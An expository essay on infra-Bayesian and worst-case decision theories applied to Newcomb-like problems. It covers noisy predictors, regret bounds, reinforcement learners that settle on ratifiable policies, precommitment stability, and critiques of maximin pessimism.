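The second part of the theorem covers policies that are only nearly optimal. If a family of policies approaches the lowest worst-case loss as γ approaches 1, its loss against an accurate Omega also approaches L*, because the worst case is never better than the accurate one. So an agent that has Gelb's model of Omega among its hypotheses, and has low regret on that hypothesis, must end up doing nearly as well as the updateless policy. The theorem doesn't provide an algorithm that achieves low regret.

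### A predictor that is sometimes wrong

The full-box version of transparent Newcomb is unstable, so neither theorem applies to it. With a perfect Omega, the agent never has a chance to refute a false prediction of two-boxing, so its worst case stays the same no matter how many times it plays.

Gelb adds noise to the problem. If Omega predicts that the agent would two-box on seeing a full box, Omega still fills the box with a small probability ε. This makes the problem pseudocausal, because the agent always has some chance of seeing a full box after a false prediction. Let ε be 0.01, and let the loss run from 0 for receiving $1,001,000 to 1 for receiving nothing. Receiving $1,000,000 then has a loss of about 0.001, and receiving $1,000 has a loss of about 0.999.

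An agent that always two-boxes loses 0.99 × 0.999 = 0.989 on average, because it finds a full box once in a hundred rounds. An agent that one-boxes only if the box is full loses 0.001 per round when Omega predicts accurately. If Omega wrongly expects it always to two-box, it finds an empty box with probability 0.99, takes both and loses 0.999. With probability 0.01 it finds a full box and refutes the prediction. If the adversary makes m such predictions in n rounds, the mean loss is

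0.99ᵐ × (0.999m + 0.001(n − m)) / n.

The adversary chooses the m that makes this as large as possible.

| Rounds | False predictions in the worst case | Worst mean loss of one-boxing only if full | In money, per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.989 | $11,000 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.979 | $20,900 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.903 | $97,000 |
| 100 | 99 | 0.366 | $635,000 |
| 1,000 | 98 | 0.037 | $964,000 |
| 10,000 | 89 | 0.004 | $997,000 |
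| 100,000 | 0 | 0.001 | $1,000,000 |

In the money column, a contradiction counts as $1,001,000. Always two-boxing has a worst case of 0.989, or $11,000 a round, however many rounds there are.

In a single round the two policies tie. In a series of up to about 100 rounds, the adversary does best to mispredict nearly every time. In a longer series, it makes just under 100 false predictions, because each further one would raise the surviving loss by about 1% or less and cut the surviving probability by 1%. False predictions therefore make up a smaller share of all predictions as the series gets longer. From about 99,000 rounds on, even one false prediction isn't worth making, because it would add only about 1 to a total loss that is about 99 by then, and would still cut the surviving probability by 1%.

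With two rounds, the worst-case agent already prefers the one-boxing policy, but only by 0.01. An agent that is still learning tolerates some regret, so a margin this small gives it little reason to one-box. With 1,000 rounds, the margin is 0.95.

How long this takes depends on how often Omega errs. When ε is small, the worst mean loss over a long series is roughly 0.37 / (εn), until it nears the 0.001 that the agent loses anyway. If Omega errs once in a million rounds, the agent needs about ten million rounds to bring its worst mean loss down to 0.037. This is Kosoy's point about problems that are close to being unstable. Repetition helps least when Omega is very reliable, which is also when one-boxing looks most attractive in the usual story.

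### Adding a constant to every loss

Suppose the agent also pays a fixed fee in every outcome. Under UDT, the fee adds the same amount to every policy's expected loss, so it cannot change which policy is best. Under DDT it can, because a contradiction still counts as a loss of 0. If the fee is c, it raises the agent's expected loss from a prediction that survives with probability p by only p × c. The fee therefore makes risky false predictions less attractive to the adversary compared with accurate ones.

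In a single round of the button problem, the worst case for always pressing A is then the larger of c, which applies if the prediction is accurate, and 0.5 × (1 + c), which applies if it is false. The worst case for always pressing C is 0.25 + c.

| Constant added | Always press A | Always press C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.25 |

With any constant above 0.5, the agent presses A without needing to play again. The constant works like a larger Nirvana reward. Adding 0.5 to every loss is the same as valuing a contradiction at $6 instead of $4.

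Kosoy calls this dependence an odd property, which none of the other theories in the comparison has. Kosoy suggests it may be an inevitable consequence of learning, since learning theory needs bounds on losses, but hasn't yet worked this explanation out. The dependence means that someone has to decide which outcome has a loss of 0. Gelb gives that loss to the best outcome in each problem, which is the least favourable choice for agreement with UDT. An agent that meets many problems might instead use one scale for all of them. If the best payoff in any problem were $8, the losses in the button problem would be 0.5 for $4, 0.625 for $3 and 1 for nothing. Always pressing A would then have a worst-case loss of 0.5, so the agent would press A in a single round.

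Repetition can have the same effect as a constant. In a long series, a contradiction in one round also cancels the losses from all the others, which gives the adversary more reason to avoid one. In the noisy Newcomb's problem, the agent loses at least 0.001 in every round, and after about 99,000 rounds these losses add up to enough to deter every false prediction.

### The idealised version

If the constant grows without limit, the adversary will give up any amount of harm to avoid even a tiny risk of a contradiction. Kosoy calls the decision rule that results idealised disambiguative decision theory (IDDT). For a problem with a single known rule, it gives a policy σ the value

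V(σ) = max E[L] under ν_π, with the maximum over all policies π for which supp(ν_π) ⊆ C_σ.

A prediction counts only if the agent has no chance of refuting it. Adding a constant raises every policy's value by the same amount, so it no longer affects the ranking. In the button problem, an agent that always presses A has some chance of refuting each prediction except the accurate one. Pressing A therefore has value 0, and the agent presses A in a single round.

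In a stable problem, every policy that IDDT recommends is also best according to FDT. If the problem is also pseudocausal, IDDT recommends all of FDT's best policies. This makes it look like the better theory, but Kosoy objects that its discontinuous dependence on probabilities rules out learning.

The noisy Newcomb's problem shows the discontinuity. For any ε above 0, the agent has some chance of refuting a false prediction of two-boxing, so that prediction doesn't count under IDDT and the one-boxing policy has a loss of 0.001. If ε is exactly 0, the false prediction counts in full and the loss is 0.999. In the variant where the agent must pay $1 for permission to take one box, IDDT recommends paying if ε is one in a trillion but not if ε is zero.

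A learning agent can only estimate such probabilities, and a small error in its estimate of ε can cause a large error in the value it assigns to a policy. Suppose it has two-boxed in each of 1,000 rounds and never found a full box. This is certain to happen if ε is 0, and has a 90% chance of happening if ε is 1 in 10,000. The agent therefore has little evidence about which is true, yet IDDT gives the one-boxing policy a loss of 0.999 in the first case and 0.001 in the second.

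DDT treats these two cases almost alike. Over 1,000 rounds, the worst mean loss of the one-boxing policy is 0.999 if ε is 0 and 0.904 if ε is 1 in 10,000. The ratio between these losses is (1 − ε)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.90, which is also the probability that Omega makes no mistakes in 1,000 rounds. The adversary loses probability only as fast as the agent could gather evidence that Omega makes mistakes. So DDT approaches the updateless answer slowly because it uses only differences that the agent could have learned about from experience.

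## What have learning agents achieved in Newcomb-like environments?

Gelb proved that an agent with low regret on the right model of Omega would do nearly as well as the updateless policy, but did not construct such an agent. Some years earlier, *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) had proved that when standard learning algorithms face a predictor, a large class of them can settle only on ratifiable policies, and the best policy may not be ratifiable.

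### Agents that learn the value of actions

In a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, the next state and the reward depend on the current state and action. In a Newcomblike decision process, they can also depend on the agent's policy, which is the probability it gives each action in each state. Bell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that tries driving carefully on randomly chosen days. Other drivers treat it the same every day during this trial. But if they know that it always drives carefully, they cut in front of it more often, so careful driving works less well than the trial suggested.

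Their version of Newcomb's problem has a single state. Let p be the probability that the agent one-boxes. The transparent box holds 5, and the opaque box holds 10 with probability p and nothing otherwise. One-boxing is then worth 10p and two-boxing 10p + 5, so the whole policy is worth

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

The best policy is always to one-box, which earns 10. Yet at every value of p, two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing.

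A value-based agent estimates the reward that follows each action and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. An ε-greedy agent takes that action except with a small probability ε, when it tries another. A softmax agent gives every action some probability, and favours the one with the highest estimate more strongly as its temperature parameter falls. In Newcomb's problem, both agents find that two-boxing yields 5 more reward, so they two-box more often. This lowers p, and their reward falls towards 5.

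Bell and colleagues call a policy strongly ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest value when the environment is responding to that policy. They prove that if a value-based agent converges to a policy, that policy is strongly ratifiable. The theorem assumes that the agent's estimates become accurate for any policy it settles on, and that it eventually almost always takes an action it rates highest. Suppose such an agent settled on a policy that sometimes takes action a, although b is better under that policy. The environment's response would settle too, so the agent would learn that b is better and stop taking a, which contradicts the assumption that it had settled on that policy.

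If the agent stops exploring, it may never learn the value of the actions it doesn't take. The theorem then guarantees only weak ratifiability, meaning that the actions the policy takes are equally good. Always one-boxing meets this condition because it involves only one action. An agent could therefore end up one-boxing, but only because it stopped trying two-boxing too soon.

Four of the problems in the paper show that ratifiable policies can be the best, the worst or somewhere in between. In the coordination game, a copy of the agent draws its move from the agent's policy, and the agent gets 2 if both play A, 1 if both play B and 0 otherwise. In Death in Damascus, the agent goes to Damascus or Aleppo, Death chooses a city using the agent's probabilities, and the agent gets 10 if they don't meet. In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, the opponent also uses the agent's probabilities, and a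 win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10.

| Problem | Strongly ratifiable policies, with average reward | Best policy, with average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | always two-box (5) | always one-box (10) |
| Coordination game | always A (2); always B (1); A with probability 1/3 (0.67) | always A (2) |
| Death in Damascus | each city with probability 1/2 (5) | the same (5) |
| Loss-averse rock-paper-scissors | each move with probability 1/3 (−3) | always the same move (0) |

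These results depend on what Omega predicts. Bell and colleagues point out that Newcomb's problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process if Omega predicts each individual choice with a fixed accuracy, as in most versions of the problem. A value-based agent learns to one-box in this case, provided Omega is accurate enough. The agent goes wrong when Omega responds to the agent's action probabilities, because the agent then compares the two actions under the same prediction.

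### Agents that never settle

Every problem in which the environment responds continuously to the policy has a strongly ratifiable policy, but a learning agent may not reach it. An ε-greedy agent cannot converge in Death in Damascus, because it never gives the two cities equal probability. A softmax agent can, so Bell and colleagues tested one in a version where meeting Death in Aleppo gives a reward of 5. If the agent goes to Aleppo with probability q, its expected reward is 10 − 5q there and 10q in Damascus. The two are equal at q = 2/3, which is also the best policy. Over 5,000 rounds, the agent reliably found this mixture if its temperature fell slowly enough.

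Slow cooling doesn't always make a softmax agent converge. Bell and colleagues constructed a three-action problem whose only ratifiable policy is an even mixture of the actions. A softmax agent near that mixture tends to move away from it, and they proved that the agent almost surely never converges.

In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, softmax agents didn't converge in any of the five runs shown, and neither did ε-greedy agents, though Bell and colleagues could not prove that they never would. While an ε-greedy agent mostly plays rock, paper looks best, so it switches to paper and later to scissors. Each cycle takes longer than the last because the agent's estimates average over an ever longer history. With ε at 0.01, the agent mostly draws and averages about −0.09 a round, whereas converging to the ratifiable policy would give it −3.

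Bell and colleagues mention that agents could instead learn the value of whole policies. Earlier work had shown that such agents usually converge to the best policy they consider. In Newcomb's problem, they would compare values of 10 and 5, as UDT does.

### The first infra-Bayesian implementation

Aryal and colleagues built an agent that compares policies in this way, for problems with a single state and finitely many outcomes. It represents its beliefs as a finite list of affine measures. It can combine hypotheses with weights, as in a Bayesian prior, or pool them without weights, in which case it judges each policy by the hypothesis under which that policy does worst. For a bandit problem, where the agent repeatedly chooses among "arms" with unknown rewards, it also stores how often it has pulled each arm and how often that arm has given a reward.

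In each round, the agent finds the worst-case value of each candidate policy, including randomised ones. It picks the policy with the highest value, draws an action from it, and passes both the policy and the action to the environment. After seeing the outcome, it applies the infra-Bayesian update and rescales. When its beliefs consisted of a single affine measure, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four test problems, as the theory predicts.

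In the Newcomb test, the transparent box holds 1 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing.

| | Predicted to one-box | Predicted to two-box |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | 10 | 0 |
| Two-box | 11 | 1 |

The predictor reads the agent's policy. If the agent one-boxes with probability p and the predictor's accuracy is α, it predicts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). A policy's average reward is 10 times this probability, plus 1 whenever the agent two-boxes:

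10 × [p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p) = 11 − 10α + p(20α − 11).

The last term rises with p if 20α is above 11, so the agent should always one-box when α is above 0.55 and always two-box when it is below. The simulated agent switched between the two at this threshold. At α = 0.9, one-boxing earns 9 and two-boxing earns 2. At α = 0.55, every policy earns 5.5.

This shows that the program calculates correctly, but not that it can learn about a predictor. Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so, as they write, "there is nothing to be learned" in this setting. The worst-case rule also makes no difference here. With everything known, each policy leads to only one distribution, so an agent that maximised the expected reward of its policy would do the same. Aryal and colleagues conclude that the agent outperforms classical decision theories, but in this test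 it earns more than CDT and not EDT, which also one-boxes. They also report optimal behaviour in Death in Damascus and the coordination game.

### What caution costs

The agent did learn in another experiment, the trap bandit, which contains no predictor. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is either safe or risky, and in a risky world the 0.7 arm also carries a small chance of a 1,000 loss. The worst-case agent assigns no probabilities to the two kinds of world, while the Bayesian agents start with a prior probability that the world is risky. Regret here is the shortfall in reward from the best policy for the true world.

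| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Worst-case | 9.6 | 144 | 0.04 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% risky | 9.6 | 144 | 0.04 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 609.6 | 960 | 0.65 |
| 1% | Worst-case | 39.6 | 40 | 0 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 0.4 | 4.8 | 0.015 |

(The Bayesian agents in the table always take the action with the highest expected value. Others that explored by sampling from their beliefs did similarly.)

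The figures fit runs of 100 rounds with a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. Pulling that arm yields 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 on average, 9.6 less than pulling the other arm. In the mostly risky worlds, the worst-case agent therefore typically pulled the trapped arm once, while the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior pulled it more than 60 times. In a safe world, each pull of the poorer arm adds 0.4 to regret, so a median regret of 39.6 means the worst-case agent chose that arm in 99 of 100 rounds.

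Pulling the higher-reward arm gains 0.4 if the world is safe and loses 9.6 if it is risky, so it is worthwhile on average if the chance of a risky world is below 4%. The experiment shows that the worst-case agent is protected against a badly wrong prior but earns less reward than it could have when a good prior was available. It could avoid most of this loss by assigning weights to the two kinds of world, but it would then depend on those weights as the Bayesian agent depends on its prior.

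In a further test, the agent knew only that one arm pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and that these probabilities could change every round. It always chose the second arm, which guarantees 0.4. If the true probabilities stay at 0.7 and 0.4, the agent earns 0.3 less per round, on average, than it would from the first arm. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that its regret still grows linearly. But measured against the best guarantee, which is 0.4 per round, the agent has no regret in this example.

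### How fast can an agent learn an imprecise hypothesis?

The theoretical work measures regret against the best guarantee. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Kosoy studied bandits in which each hypothesis assigns a credal set to every arm. In each round, the agent chooses an arm, and nature draws the outcome from any distribution in that arm's set. The distribution can depend on all earlier rounds and on the arm just chosen.

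Kosoy's algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that still fit the evidence. It plays the best arm of the hypothesis with the highest guarantee until the outcomes let it narrow the set. Over N rounds, its total regret grows as √N, apart from logarithmic factors, so 100 times as many rounds cut the average regret per round to about a tenth. If a suitable gap separates the hypotheses, total regret grows only as the logarithm of N.

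These rates need strong assumptions. The hypotheses must form a family with a limited number of parameters, and each must constrain average outcomes by linear equations. In Kosoy's traffic-light example, the average number of leisure trips is an unknown constant, but residents may divide the trips between the beach and the cinema in any way. Fixing the average total is an equation, so the theorem applies. A hypothesis that sets only a minimum number of trips is an inequality. Kosoy shows that for some families of inequalities the rate gets worse as the number of dimensions grows, and no fixed power of N below 1 covers them all.

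*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives a more general theory. It defines a coefficient that measures how much regret the agent must risk on hypotheses that its actions cannot distinguish from its current predictions to within an error ε. If the coefficient shrinks in proportion to ε and the agent can make good enough predictions, regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can keep regret below T^c for any fixed c < 1.

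The predictions come from a kind of market in which each hypothesis has a bettor. A true hypothesis's bettor profits whenever the market price strays from what the hypothesis allows. Total wealth is fixed, so the price cannot keep straying for long. Another bettor profits when the market overestimates the reward, which stops the agent from being too optimistic. Appel and Kosoy use this method to get a √T rate for episodes of several steps with a finite number of visible states, where the best earlier rate was T^(2/3).

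Neither work provides a fast algorithm. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that achieves the √T rate for linear problems in which the arms and outcomes each fill a ball. Kosoy and Pathak had first proved a rate of T^(2/3), which the AI model GPT-6 Astra helped them improve. If the outcomes instead form a simplex, as probabilities over a finite list do, the problem is NP-hard, so under standard assumptions even an agent that knows the true hypothesis cannot efficiently find the best arm. The paper also gives a case where finding the best arm is easy but learning is still hard.

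### Do these guarantees cover predictors?

They cover a predictor that forecasts the agent's plan for the current round, provided each arm is a complete plan. Appel and Kosoy allow this, since an "action" in their theory can be a policy for a whole episode. In repeated counterfactual mugging, the arms are "pay when asked" and "refuse when asked", and a learner with low regret comes to pay when asked, because that arm has the higher average payoff. The same method works in the full-box version of transparent Newcomb. The hypothesis specifies which outcomes belong to which plan, so the adversary cannot substitute a false prediction.

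However, this treats the agent as committed to its plan for the round, so it never has to decide again after the coin lands heads. The number of arms also grows quickly with the number of possible observations. With two actions and ten observations, there are 1,024 plans. In an ordinary bandit with unrelated arms, regret grows as the square root of the product of the number of arms and the number of rounds. Ignoring constants, reducing average regret to a tenth of the reward range would take about 100,000 rounds with ten observations and about 100 million with twenty. Faster learning requires hypotheses that connect the plans to each other.

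Gelb's model avoids listing plans as arms, but none of these bounds applies to it directly. Its state includes a prediction that the agent cannot see, but the bound for episodes assumes the agent can see the state. The model also removes probability when the agent contradicts a prediction, while the bounds concern sets of ordinary probability distributions. Kosoy and Pathak mention opponents who can predict the agent, but only as a reason to study hypotheses that leave something unspecified.

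A predictor that looks beyond the current round is harder still. Suppose Omega fills the box only if the agent will one-box in this round and the next 99. In these theories, a hypothesis can make the outcome depend on the agent's current plan but not on its later ones, so it has to allow that an agent who one-boxes may find the box either full or empty. One-boxing then guarantees nothing, while two-boxing guarantees $1,000. Measured against these guarantees, an agent that two-boxes forever has no regret, even though always one-boxing would earn $1,000,000 a round.

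## Is the remaining disagreement a fault of the worst-case theory?

In the full-box version of transparent Newcomb, a perfect Omega gives $1,000,000 only to agents that would leave the extra $1,000 behind. UDT selects that policy, but the worst-case agent has no reason to adopt it, however many rounds it plays. In an online exchange with a critic of the Nirvana rule, Kosoy leaned towards the view that this is not a defect, because in problems of this kind UDT requires something that a learning agent cannot do.

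### Obeying a hypothesis after it has failed

Kosoy's argument concerns observations that a hypothesis rules out completely. A learner that makes such an observation has to drop the hypothesis and act on the others it holds. It therefore can't keep following the policy that was best under the dropped hypothesis, even though UDT may require it to. Kosoy calls continuing to follow that policy "too updateless".

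In the empty-box version, for example, UDT recommends one-boxing if the box is empty and two-boxing if it is full, and an agent with this policy should never see an empty box. Suppose the agent assigns probability w to facing this Omega, and otherwise expects an ordinary game in which a coin toss decides whether the box is full. Planning to leave the $1,000 beside an empty box gains $1,000,000 if Omega is real. In the ordinary game, it loses $1,000 half the time, or $500 on average. UDT therefore recommends the plan whenever w is above about 0.0005.

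Let w be 0.001, and suppose the agent finds an empty box. Omega would have filled the box, so the agent now knows that the game is the ordinary one. It still leaves the $1,000 because of a hypothesis that it gave one chance in a thousand and has just seen refuted. In counterfactual mugging, by contrast, the agent sees the coin land heads, which is consistent with the description of Omega.

Kosoy agrees that agents should give up some Bayesian updating for reflective consistency, which means not wanting to replace one's own decision rule. But some problems reward agents for pointless traits. Yudkowsky gives the example of a problem that rewards agents for picking whichever option comes first in the alphabet, which doesn't make it rational to choose that way. Decision theorists therefore need a test of which problems are fair. Kosoy proposes making pseudocausality part of that test, arguing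 that agents can't learn without it.

This argument works better for the empty-box version than for the full-box one. In the empty-box version, the worst-case agent also plans to leave the $1,000, so it is too updateless by the same standard. In the full-box version, an agent that follows UDT finds a full box every time, takes only that box, and never sees anything its hypothesis rules out. Only an agent that Omega expects to two-box would be surprised by a full box. Such an agent can't learn from its usual experience what Omega does for one-boxers, but it could find out by switching to the one-boxing plan for a few rounds. A bandit learner whose arms are whole plans does this and ends up one-boxing. Kosoy dismisses that method as blind trial and error that fails to exploit regularities in the world. That is a fair complaint about efficiency, but in making it Kosoy concedes that an agent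 able to commit to a plan for each round can learn.

The critic expected good learning agents to solve such problems despite the difficulties. Kosoy answered that "there's probably a literal impossibility theorem lurking there", but did not state or prove one. Any such theorem would need an assumption that rules out the learner that treats whole plans as arms.

### Agents that ask which programs are running

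Kosoy then corrected part of the argument. The correction concerns infra-Bayesian physicalism, a variant that Kosoy and Appel presented in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021). An ordinary infra-Bayesian agent treats itself as separate from its environment, whereas a physicalist agent's hypotheses describe the physical world and the outputs of programs together. Roughly speaking, a calculation called the bridge transform determines which programs the physical world is running, and the agent uses the result to locate itself in the world.

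This requires imprecise beliefs. If the agent were certain of a program's output, every possible world would count as running the program, just as one could say that every world computes 2 + 2. The agent must also leave its own future behaviour open, or most policies would contradict its hypothesis.

Kosoy stated, without giving a proof, that a physicalist agent would one-box in a straightforward repeated version of the full-box problem. If so, the ordinary theory fails there because of how it represents the predictor, and the requirements of learning are not to blame. Physicalist agents would still depart from UDT in more complicated problems. Kosoy gave two examples:

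- The agent presses button A or B and then plays Newcomb's problem. Omega fills the box only if the agent would one-box after pressing either button. A UDT agent one-boxes and gets $1,000,000. A physicalist agent may regard the version of itself that pressed the other button as "not really me", and so as unpredictable. In the worst case that version two-boxes and the box is empty, so the agent takes both boxes.
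- The agent sees a green or red light, presses A or B, and then plays Newcomb's problem. Omega fills the box if the agent would one-box after green and A, or after green and B. But the light is always red. A UDT agent plans to one-box after green and two-box after red, and gets $1,001,000. A physicalist agent that remembered a green light would conclude that its assumptions about the world were wrong, so it may two-box after either colour and get only $1,000.

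The second example revives the original argument, because the best policy again depends on what the agent would do after an impossible observation.

Physicalism also has its own problem, the monotonicity principle, which says that the agent acts as if no event had negative value. The agent assumes the worst about everything it can't observe, so it supposes that copies of any bad event already exist somewhere. If further copies matter little, causing one more seems to do almost no harm. Kosoy considers this the strongest objection to physicalism. The principle follows only if the agent's uncertainty allows anything to be simulated somewhere, and Kosoy doesn't know whether the theory needs that assumption.

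### FDT as the standard of correctness

Kosoy judges DDT by whether it agrees with FDT, but also considers FDT ill-defined because nobody knows how to define logical counterfactuals rigorously. Kosoy concedes that one may doubt whether this reasoning is coherent.

Judging DDT by whether it matches FDT is coherent for the standard puzzles, because their descriptions supply a distribution over outcomes for every policy. Anyone can therefore calculate what FDT recommends and compare it with DDT's choice. Outside these puzzles, FDT may give no answer for DDT to match. Even where FDT's answer is clear, the comparison can't persuade someone who thinks two-boxing is rational, because that person rejects FDT as the standard.

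Kosoy therefore proposed another standard, which is whether an agent that follows a theory would want to bind itself in advance. A precommitment game adds options to an ordinary decision problem:

1. Each new option binds the agent to a particular policy in the original problem.
2. An agent that takes one of these options makes no further decisions.
3. The game specifies which outcomes with a precommitment correspond to which outcomes without one.

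A theory is precommitment-stable in a game if at least one of the policies it ranks best involves no precommitment. EDT fails this test in XOR blackmail. Before any letter arrives, an EDT agent knows that it would pay the blackmailer, so it would spend up to $990, the difference between the two policies' average losses, to bind itself to refuse. CDT fails in Newcomb's problem because a CDT agent would pay, before the prediction is made, to bind itself to one-boxing.

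| Theory | Stable in these precommitment games | A problem where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | formally causal games | XOR blackmail |
| CDT | games where the precommitment directly affects only the actions it fixes | Newcomb's problem |
| IDDT | pseudocausal games | transparent Newcomb, full-box version |

Kosoy first gave a broader condition for CDT, then found that treatment problematic and replaced it. If a game meets the condition for EDT or CDT, its translation into DDT is pseudocausal, and DDT is stable in it even when the game is played only once. For other pseudocausal games, Kosoy expects DDT to be stable after repetition but has not worked out the statement. By this standard, the worst-case theories do better than EDT and CDT, and the comparison doesn't rely on FDT.

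By the new standard, the worst-case agent is still at fault in the full-box version. Suppose the agent can bind itself, before Omega makes its prediction, to one-box if the box is full. Binding itself is an action, so doing it would contradict any prediction that the agent would stay free. The adversary therefore has to predict accurately, and binding guarantees $1,000,000. Every policy without the precommitment guarantees at most $1,000, so the agent would pay up to $999,000 to be bound. CDT fails in the same way in Newcomb's problem. Kosoy accepts this failure and is willing to sacrifice reflective consistency where a problem isn't pseudocausal.

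Precommitment stability is also a weak test of whether a theory gives good advice. A theory that ranked all options equally would pass, because an option without a precommitment would always be tied for best.

### Who tells the agent about Omega?

The critic in Kosoy's exchange also thought that the worst-case description assumes what it seems to explain. Whoever writes down Gelb's model must already know what Omega does for each policy it might expect, so the agent's one-boxing is unsurprising. Appel's derivation of Nirvana doesn't explain where that knowledge comes from, and neither does UDT.

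Kosoy replies that CDT and EDT also assume knowledge of the world, each in the form that suits it, and that we should compare learning agents instead. Ordinary reinforcement learners fail to get the best reward in some repeated Newcomb-like games, but an infra-Bayesian agent with low regret gets it whenever the game is pseudocausal.

In repeated counterfactual mugging, such an agent could learn from its own history that paying is linked to winning. If it spends 200 rounds paying whenever Omega asks, and then 200 rounds refusing, it will win about 100 prizes in the first half and none in the second. It can notice this link without ever supposing that its program returned something other than what it did.

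This is a good reply in principle, but it depends on an agent that can find the right hypothesis among many. Kosoy described low regret as a goal that algorithms should meet, and thought it very likely that a suitable algorithm exists for models like Gelb's. Neither the published regret bounds nor the Newcomb test by Aryal and colleagues provides such an algorithm.

### A choice faced once

Even if an agent can learn about Omega, agreement after many rounds may be of little use to one that meets Omega only once. Kosoy thinks that learning requires some repetition anyway, but that the rounds needn't be identical as long as the agent gathers enough information to become confident about which game it is playing.

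But the worst-case agent uses repetition for more than learning the rules. In the button problem, it knows the rules from the start and still presses C if it plays only once.

A better reply is that the agent makes other decisions during its life. Because a contradiction removes a whole history, losses elsewhere in that history deter the adversary just as a fixed fee in every outcome would. An agent that faces the button problem once therefore prefers A if it loses more than $2 over the rest of its life, compared with the best life it could have. Almost any realistic agent would lose more than that.

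This reply recovers the updateless answer in a single button problem, but it strangely makes the agent's choice depend on losses that have nothing to do with Omega. An agent whose only other loss is a $3 parking fee presses A, while one that parks for free presses C. The reply also doesn't help in the full-box version with a perfect Omega, because the adversary can make its false prediction there without risking a contradiction.

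### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Because infra-Bayesian agents have a prior over hypotheses, they assume the worst only about what is both unknown and unknowable, as Kosoy puts it. According to the BSPS's *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, standard and imprecise Bayesians generally behave alike in the long run, once more evidence of the same type makes little difference. The choice between them therefore matters most when evidence is scarce.

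*Knightian uncertainty*, an essay that rejects the maximin rule, argues that the rule doesn't even protect an agent from bad outcomes. In its example, an agent faces one of two boxes without knowing which, and must choose drawer A or drawer B.

| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99%: lose $1,000; 1%: gain $99,300 (average $3) | gain $2 |
| Box 2 | 99%: lose $1,000; 1%: gain $99,500 (average $5) | gain $10 |

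The lowest average is $3 for drawer A and $2 for drawer B, so the maximin agent chooses A. It will almost certainly lose $1,000, although B would have guaranteed a gain. This happens because the agent assumes the worst about the box but averages over the known odds inside each drawer.

Part of the oddity comes from valuing every dollar equally. An expected-utility maximiser that did so would also choose A if it was more than 5/6 sure of facing Box 1. A learning theorist can add that the guarantee concerns averages over many rounds, but with these odds it would take about 100 million rounds for the typical variation in average winnings to fall to $1, the difference between the two guarantees.

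Another objection is that aversion to ambiguity makes an agent exploitable. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, argue that under general conditions such agents will give up for no gain what they could have kept for free. A worst-case agent that keeps to its original plan seems able to avoid this. If one plan leaves it $1 poorer than another whatever happens, the first plan's guarantee is also $1 lower, so the agent won't choose it. The offsets then stop the agent from switching to the poorer plan later. But this protection requires the agent to let payoffs on excluded branches influence its choices, and anyone who thinks it irrational to pay in counterfactual mugging will object to that too.

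David Matolcsi published a mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism in 2023. Its technical companion, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, calls the guarantees for learning agents "pretty weak", though an improvement on the classical theory. Matolcsi's main worry is that an agent preparing for the worst may have no sensible plan for when it gets lucky.

Suppose an agent loses 3 units of utility each day the weather is bad and 1 each day it touches a hot stove, and nothing it does affects the weather. The agent follows an absurd policy: it touches the stove every day until the weather breaks a certain pattern, then never touches it again. In this pattern, the weather is good on exactly those days whose number is divisible by a perfect square greater than 1 (days 4, 8, 9, 12 and so on), so about 61% of days are bad in the long run.

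| Hypothesis about the weather | Worst average loss if it never touches the stove | Worst average loss under the absurd policy |
|---|---|---|
| Anything can happen | 3 | 3 |
| Days divisible by 4 or 9 are always good | 2 | 2.82 |

Under the first hypothesis, the adversary does best to make every day bad. This breaks the pattern on day 4, so the absurd policy has almost no regret. But if the real weather follows the pattern, the agent burns its hand every day. Under the second hypothesis, the adversary does best to follow the pattern, so the policy has a regret of 0.82 and a good learner must avoid it. The agent needs a hypothesis that explains most of its good luck, even though that luck is unrelated to stoves.

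One remedy is to add hypotheses under which everything apart from the stove causes at most a certain average loss. Matolcsi asks over what period the agent should take the average. If the period is fixed, a world with longer and longer runs of good and bad days will refute the hypothesis. If the period is the agent's whole life, testing the hypothesis may do the agent too much harm. For example, to test whether stoves start turning things to gold halfway through its life, the agent would have to spend half its life getting burned.

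Kosoy answered that an agent that touches the stove is exploring, as chemists did when they played with dangerous substances. Matolcsi replied that this agent has already burned its hand many times, and that good weather shouldn't remove its reason to stop. Kosoy then agreed that an agent with low regret could still touch the stove, but argued that a natural learning algorithm would do so only if some plausible hypothesis made it worthwhile. Matolcsi's example therefore shows a gap in the guarantee, but it doesn't show that a sensible algorithm would touch the stove.

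Kosoy looked for a stronger requirement that would close the gap. Kosoy proposed that the agent should converge to a policy that remains best when the world contains a little noise, but withdrew the proposal because two hypotheses can both be true of the same world without sharing a best policy. Kosoy also considered letting the agent randomise in a way that the adversary can't observe. This might rule out pointless actions, but the adversary could then no longer act as a predictor that knows what the agent will do, so the theory would lose at least some of the Newcomb-like problems it can now describe.
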